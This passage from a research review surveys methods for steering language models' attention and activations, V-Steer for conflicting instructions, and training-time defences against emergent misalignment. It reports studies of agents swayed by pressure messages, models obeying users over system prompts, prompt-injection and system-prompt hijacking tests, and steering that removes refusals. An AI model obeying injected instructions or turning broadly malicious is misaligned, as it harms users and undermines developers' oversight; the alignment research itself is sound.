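The persistence test is harder to pass. Once steering stops, it can affect the model only through the text already written. To measure how much influence text can preserve, Xiang let models write freely and then tested whether a program could tell from the text alone which of two prompts they had received. After 512 tokens, the program could still distinguish prompts in different languages more than 80% of the time, but it could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in detail, phrasing or genre. The language lasted because each new word continued a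 text already in that language. Even so, between 4 and 11 of every 32 texts from one of the models switched language partway through.

In the trading simulation's handovers, several models continued a course that another model had begun, which suggests that goals can persist in the same way. Steering an agent only at the start of a task might therefore affect what it does long after the steering stops. The effect would disappear in a new conversation, which has neither the history nor the instruction, so steering fails the transfer test too.

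The dispositions a model acquires in training do not depend on a particular prompt, and they can compete with a prompted goal. Arike and colleagues found that their pressure messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to have. For example, an email about the needs of pension funds influenced agents more than a blunt demand for profits. Boosting attention to the goal could help an agent resist such appeals, but the agent would be just as susceptible once the boost ended.

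Steering also depends on dispositions the model learned in training. In one experiment, Menon and colleagues asked for profits in the system prompt and for lower emissions in a user message. GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed the user. Training has given these models different habits about whose instructions to follow. Extra attention can make an instruction more influential, but only if the model is already inclined to act on instructions from that source.

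No published study seems to have shown that steering attention while a model runs changes its trained dispositions. Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in the prompt, and recommended that others study the goals models acquire in training. Changing those goals would normally require changing the model's parameters. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) distinguishes its method, which redirects a model's attention while it drives a car without changing its parameters, from training a model to attend where people look, which does change them.

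Attention steering could be combined with training. Researchers could record what a model does while they steer its attention towards a goal, train it to behave that way without the steering, and then remove the goal from the prompt. If the model still chose that goal over another in unfamiliar situations, the steering would have helped to create a lasting disposition, although the training would have made it last.

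## Changing the represented goal instead of the attention paid to it

Moving a model's attention can leave its behaviour unchanged, because attention only determines how much of each position's content a head uses. If two positions hold the same content, moving attention from one to the other makes no difference. The head may also have little influence on the next word, or other heads may supply the same information. Some researchers have therefore tried to change the content itself, either while the model runs or during training.

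### The dispute over attention as explanation

Computer scientists argued about a version of this problem in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied networks that read a text, such as a film review, and weight its words by attention before classifying it. The weights agreed only weakly with other measures of which words mattered, such as how much removing a word changed the output. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that produced almost the same output.

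Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the original weights can be meaningful even if other weights exist. Jain and Wallace had picked their alternatives separately for each text, but a real model has to produce all its weights by a single rule. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to give the original outputs with different weights, then passed both sets of weights to a simpler network. It did better with the original weights, so they contained useful information. On some datasets, however, attention had little to explain, because equal weights for every word worked about as well as learned ones.

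The two results are compatible, because attention weights can reveal something about how a model works and still be a poor measure of how much each word influences its output. Both teams studied recurrent networks, but the same holds for transformers, which often give a lot of attention to tokens that carry little information. Researchers who want to know what a head contributes now tend to look at its content as well as its attention weights, and to test their conclusions by changing the model.

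### V-Steer

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this to prompts with two conflicting instructions. The system message might tell a model to answer in English while the user asks for French. Developers usually want models to follow the system message, but the models in the study mostly followed the user.

Their method, V-Steer, begins with the first word the model is about to write. A transformer scores every possible next word, and each head adds something to the predicted word's score. The contribution from position *j* is

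$$c_j=a_j\,\big(r\cdot W v_j\big),$$

where *a* is the attention weight and *v* is the content. The matrix *W* converts the head's output into the form that the rest of the network uses, and *r* is the direction that raises the predicted word's score. A position contributes a lot only if it gets attention and its content also points in that direction.

Suppose the model is about to begin with "Je". One head gives the user's instruction 20% of its attention and the system's instruction 5%. If their contents push towards "Je" by 3 and −2, weighting them by attention gives contributions of 0.6 and −0.1. V-Steer selects heads like this one, in which the user's instruction supports the predicted word more than the system's does, and multiplies the content of the user's instruction by 0.25 and that of the system's by 3.5. The contributions become 0.15 and −0.35, so the head now pushes against "Je".

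Zeng and colleagues give two reasons for using V-Steer rather than steering attention. Attention weights have to sum to one, so changing some of them also changes the influence of all the other text. Their version of attention steering made the model 2.4 times slower, while V-Steer slowed it by 1%. The slowdown is avoidable, since a program can raise attention scores by editing keys.

V-Steer and attention steering have similar effects. In the example, the head's total contribution from the two instructions would be −0.21 if attention steering used the same multipliers, compared with −0.20 for V-Steer. For any single head, the two methods' outputs point in the same direction and differ only in size. V-Steer changes how strongly existing content counts and does not replace one represented goal with another.

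V-Steer still worked better in practice, though attention steering also helped considerably. Without steering, three models followed the system message in 4% to 18% of conflicts. Attention steering raised this to between 58% and 79%, and V-Steer raised it to between 70% and 92%. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message never raised the rate above 32%.

The choice of heads mattered a lot, as the table shows for one version of the test on Llama-3.1-8B. Without steering, this model followed the system message 6.8% of the time.

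| Heads edited | Followed the system message | Replies that became repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| Those V-Steer selects | 83.5% | 0.02% |
| All | 83.9% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 58.6% | 0.35% |
| Only those V-Steer leaves out | 5.4% | 0.38% |

The formula measures only a head's direct effect on the predicted word and ignores how later layers process its output. Heads selected with a method that includes those later effects worked about equally well, so the formula seems adequate for this task.

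In a broader test of conflicting instructions, V-Steer raised the same model's average score from 11.4% to 38.3%. Adding a reminder of which instructions have priority raised it to 47.6%, about the same as a method that retrains the model (46.5%). But V-Steer didn't help against malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, where the score stayed at zero. It also slightly lowered the model's performance when the instructions agreed. For example, the score for resisting attempts to hijack the system prompt fell from 66% to 58%.

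V-Steer can favour either side of a conflict. When one instruction came from a "CEO" and the other from an "intern", the researchers used it to reduce obedience to the CEO from 42% to 15%. V-Steer therefore passes the conflict test, but the effect depends on the edited prompt and would not carry over to a new conversation.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

Mini and colleagues studied how a network represents a target, using the maze agent that sometimes seeks cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By looking at these grids, they found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was.

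To test what the channels do, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely action at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's location, but also carry some other information. The 40% figure probably understates their influence, since the agent may take the same turn for two different cheese locations.

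The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to take each step on the direct path to the chosen square. The average probability per step was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

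This edit may not change the agent's goal. The agent goes somewhere new, but it may still be pursuing cheese, which it wrongly represents as being there. It also ignores the false location in some mazes, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. A clearer change of goal would make it respond differently to cheese whose location it represents correctly.

### Why redundancy weakens a single lever

Redundancy makes it easier to add a signal than to remove one. Suppose 12 channels each carry one unit of evidence about the cheese, and later layers add them up. Silencing one channel leaves 11 of the 12 units, but in a maze without cheese, raising one channel to 12 units recreates the whole signal. Similarly, boosting one attention head might introduce an instruction's influence, but after cutting that head's attention to a temptation, every other head can still carry information about it.

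*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) describes an attempt to remove an unwanted behaviour by setting four associated features to zero while a model ran. The behaviour still appeared 88% of the time. After further training with the features held at zero, the rate fell to 0%. The paper attributes the first result to redundant pathways. But amplifying the features had no significant effect either, so they may have accompanied the behaviour without causing much of it.

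Training makes redundancy a bigger problem because it can strengthen any pathways that remain unblocked. If the model still needs an unwanted concept to do well on the training data, blocking one representation of that concept means that training favors forming another.

### Learning something different from the same data

Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset, can teach the model much more than they intended. A model trained to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both a narrow lesson, writing insecure code, and a broad one, being malicious. As with the coin and the end of the level, the data do not determine which lesson the model learns.

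Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to influence this choice without changing the data. They first identify a direction *d* in the model's activations that represents an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they remove the part of each activation *h* that lies along it:

$$h'=h-d\,(d\cdot h).$$

For example, if *d* is the first coordinate, an activation of (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). The model has to learn the task without that concept, and the researchers stop removing it once training ends. This resembles setting a feature's salience to zero in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, so that other features gain the value. Casademunt and colleagues reported about a tenth as many misaligned answers, with no loss of performance on the training task.

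*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports encouraging results for a related method. Blocking concepts linked to quirks of the medical records improved a model's predictions, while blocking the same number of concepts related to mortality made the predictions worse. The benefit therefore depended on which concepts were blocked, not just on restricting the model.

Changing the training data can also help, and it doesn't require identifying a concept. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines how narrow training biases a model's activations, even on unrelated text. Mixing in unrelated data during training removed most of this bias, though in some cases the model then learned the intended material less well.

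### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed in *Persona Vectors* (2025), does almost the opposite. The researchers have a model answer questions once with instructions to be evil and once with instructions to be helpful. The average difference between its activations in the two cases is a persona vector *e*. During fine-tuning they add it to the activations,

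$$\tilde h=h+\alpha e,$$

where α sets the strength, and afterwards they take it away.

Adding evil to prevent evil works much like blocking in animals. The vector already supplies the trait that would help the model match the training data, so little error remains for the model to learn it from. If matching the data takes three units of the trait and the vector provides two, the model only has to learn one, and only that one remains when the vector is removed.

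Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and four datasets of subtly harmful answers. They wanted the model to learn the narrow behaviour in the data without becoming harmful elsewhere. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with preventative steering and with the simpler method of adding 5% carefully chosen safe examples.

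| Dataset | Harmful answers elsewhere: ordinary / steering / safe examples | Harmful answers on the trained topic: ordinary / steering / safe examples |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% / 0.1% / 0.3% | 51.6% / 51.3% / 52.8% |
| Legal | 25.3% / 1.0% / 0.8% | 22.7% / 3.9% / 21.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% / 0.2% / 1.5% | 51.7% / 29.7% / 52.4% |
| Security | 26.3% / 1.8% / 1.3% | 16.8% / 6.2% / 18.2% |

Preventative steering reduced harmful answers elsewhere by 96.6% on average, but the model fully learned the narrow behaviour only for code. The safe examples reduced harmful answers by a similar amount (94.3%) without this drawback. Each figure comes from a single training run, though the pattern was similar in a model with 32 billion parameters.

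The method failed in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%. With a weak persona vector, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with a stronger one it fell to 38%. This may be because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, and the vector makes them worse. The failure seriously limits the method's use for shaping goals, since the designer wants to leave the reward in place.

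In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects while trying to prevent two other traits, sycophancy and hallucination. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, but even the strongest steering only partly prevented the traits. After training on hallucinated answers, the three models still hallucinated in 70% to 95% of cases.

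Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect on whether models refused harmful requests. In one model, the success rate of such requests fell from 72% to 4%. This unplanned gain in safety may have occurred because the vector offset damage that the hallucination data had done to the models' refusals. Steering against sycophancy improved results on some safety tests and worsened them on others. All these results also come from single runs, but they suggest that a vector can affect other traits more than the one it is named after.

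### How training works around a block

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise unwanted features instead of removing them. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into tens of thousands of features. They choose 20 of these that can cause misaligned answers when strengthened in a normal model and reduce them when weakened in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they penalise the model whenever one of these features moves further in the harmful direction than it did in the original model.

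Across six kinds of harmful advice and insecure code, this method cut emergent misalignment by 93%, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. Penalising random features did not help. In the researchers' comparison, their method also balanced safety and learning better than preventative steering did.

However, misalignment gradually returned with longer training, even with the penalty on. Freezing the layers after the blocked one did not prevent this. When the researchers repeated their search, they found new features in the same layer that could also control misalignment, and blocking both sets kept it lower. The model had evidently learned other ways to represent something useful for the training task.

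The interpretability company Goodfire describes the same problem in its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Suppose a model learns maths from solutions written in pirate slang. Its developers might try to block the pirate style by removing the matching direction from each training update, but the model will eventually learn another way to express it. Goodfire recommends methods that do not "fight against gradient descent", and names preventative steering and concept ablation among its inspirations. Goodfire is developing such methods and gives few details, so its optimism about them is weaker evidence than the experiments.

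This distinction is useful for attention too. Hiding a cue during training leaves an error that the learner may reduce by reconstructing the cue, as the River Raid agents seem to have done with the hidden riverbanks. Supplying what the cue would have contributed removes that error. Blocking a feature should therefore work best when the model can do the task equally well without it.

### Choosing a goal from what a system already knows

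All these methods adjust a behaviour or prevent a trait. Seth Herd's 2024 essay *Goals selected from learned knowledge* proposes the more ambitious step of letting a system learn about the world by any method, then selecting one of its concepts as its goal. Rewards have to convey a goal through examples, which a system can misread. Herd compares this to teaching an alien about kindness by showing it kind acts. If people could read the alien's mind, they could instead wait until it thought of kindness and signal that this was what they meant.

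The essay groups three earlier proposals. One is to give a language model agent its goals in plain language. Another, from John Wentworth, is to find the part of a network that searches for ways to reach a goal and point it at a different concept. The third, from Steve Byrnes, applies to agents with a critic, the part that estimates how good a situation is. Developers would get the agent to think about the desired concept, check its activations to confirm this, and then strengthen the connections from that concept to the critic.

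Herd acknowledges that the chosen concept may not mean quite what people think, and that its meaning may shift as the system keeps learning. Developers would also have to pause training after the system had learned good concepts but before it became dangerous. Herd therefore favours a modest goal, such as doing what people mean and checking with them, which leaves room to correct mistakes.

One reader objected that training a language model on human feedback may already select goals from its existing knowledge. Herd agreed, and suggested that "explicit goal selection" might be a better name. Another reader compared the method to telling a child not to hit his friends. The child understands the idea, but cares about it only because he is attached to his mother. Herd replied that parents can only suggest a goal, while developers could set its value directly. A third reader noted that methods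 for steering a model's activations were only about 70% accurate in unfamiliar situations.

Changing the critic may not be enough to change what an agent does. In many agents, the critic helps to train the policy but does not choose actions afterwards. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran through the end wall even though its critic assigned a higher value to standing in front of it. Byrnes's method might work better in an agent that uses its critic when planning. If training continued with the original reward, though, updates to correct the critic's errors could gradually erase the value that developers had assigned. To prevent that, developers would have to stop updating the critic or choose a goal that the reward also supports.

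### Persistence, precision and knowledge

The table compares the main approaches.

| Method | How long it lasts | Main side effect or risk | What someone has to identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention steering | While it is on | Other text loses influence | The text to emphasise |
| V-Steer | While the edited prompt is in use | The user's request may lose influence | Both conflicting instructions |
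| Activation editing | While it is on | Unrelated features change | The right direction or channel |
| Concept ablation | Beyond training | May remove something useful | The unwanted concept |
| Preventative steering | Beyond training | Can weaken intended learning | The unwanted trait |
| Choosing a learned concept | Untested | The concept may not mean what people expect | The concept and its link to motivation |

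Developers can make an activation edit more lasting by building it into the model's weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this with five models, making them either give shorter answers or stop refusing harmful requests. They then put the models through ordinary further training. On average, 73% of the effect on length survived supervised fine-tuning, and all of it survived reinforcement learning from human feedback. After supervised fine-tuning, three models kept the whole effect on length, one kept 29% of it and one lost it.

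The effect on refusals was more fragile. Only 31% of it remained after supervised fine-tuning, although just one training example in a thousand contained a refusal. By contrast, 98% remained after reinforcement learning, which used different data and put less direct pressure on refusals. This fits the expectation that a change lasts until training works against it. Even when refusals came back, training had reversed less than 1% of the edit to the weights. The models had learned another way to refuse, so checking that an edit is still in the weights does not show that the behaviour it produced has lasted.

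Precision is difficult because a network's features overlap. If *f* is the direction of some unrelated feature, adding *g* units of a steering vector *d* changes that feature by

$$g\,(d\cdot f).$$

If the steering direction and an unrelated feature's direction both have unit length and overlap by 0.2, five units of steering also add one unit of the unrelated feature. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this side effect by choosing edits that disturb a model's usual activations as little as possible. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the standard method also has the opposite of its intended effect on many inputs, and links this to a few sensitive directions that make up 1% to 5% of the steering vector's squared length.

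Steering only when necessary helps somewhat. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on an older model in which constant steering towards truthfulness raised the share of truthful answers from 67% to 94%, but cut the share of informative ones from nearly 100% to 81%. When the paper's method detects signs of an untruthful answer, it goes back ten tokens and steers from there. This kept almost all the gain in truthfulness, and 86% of answers were informative.

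Someone also has to know what to change. When Zeng and colleagues had a program find the two conflicting instructions by grouping heads with similar attention, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 34% of cases in one test. It did so in 83% of cases when they treated the whole system message and the whole user message as the two instructions. For concept ablation, someone has to recognise an unwanted concept among a model's activations. Similarly, the Pong researchers had to discover that agents were following the opponent's paddle. Preventative steering needs only a description of the trait, from which a program can generate contrasting answers, but developers still have to anticipate the trait before training.
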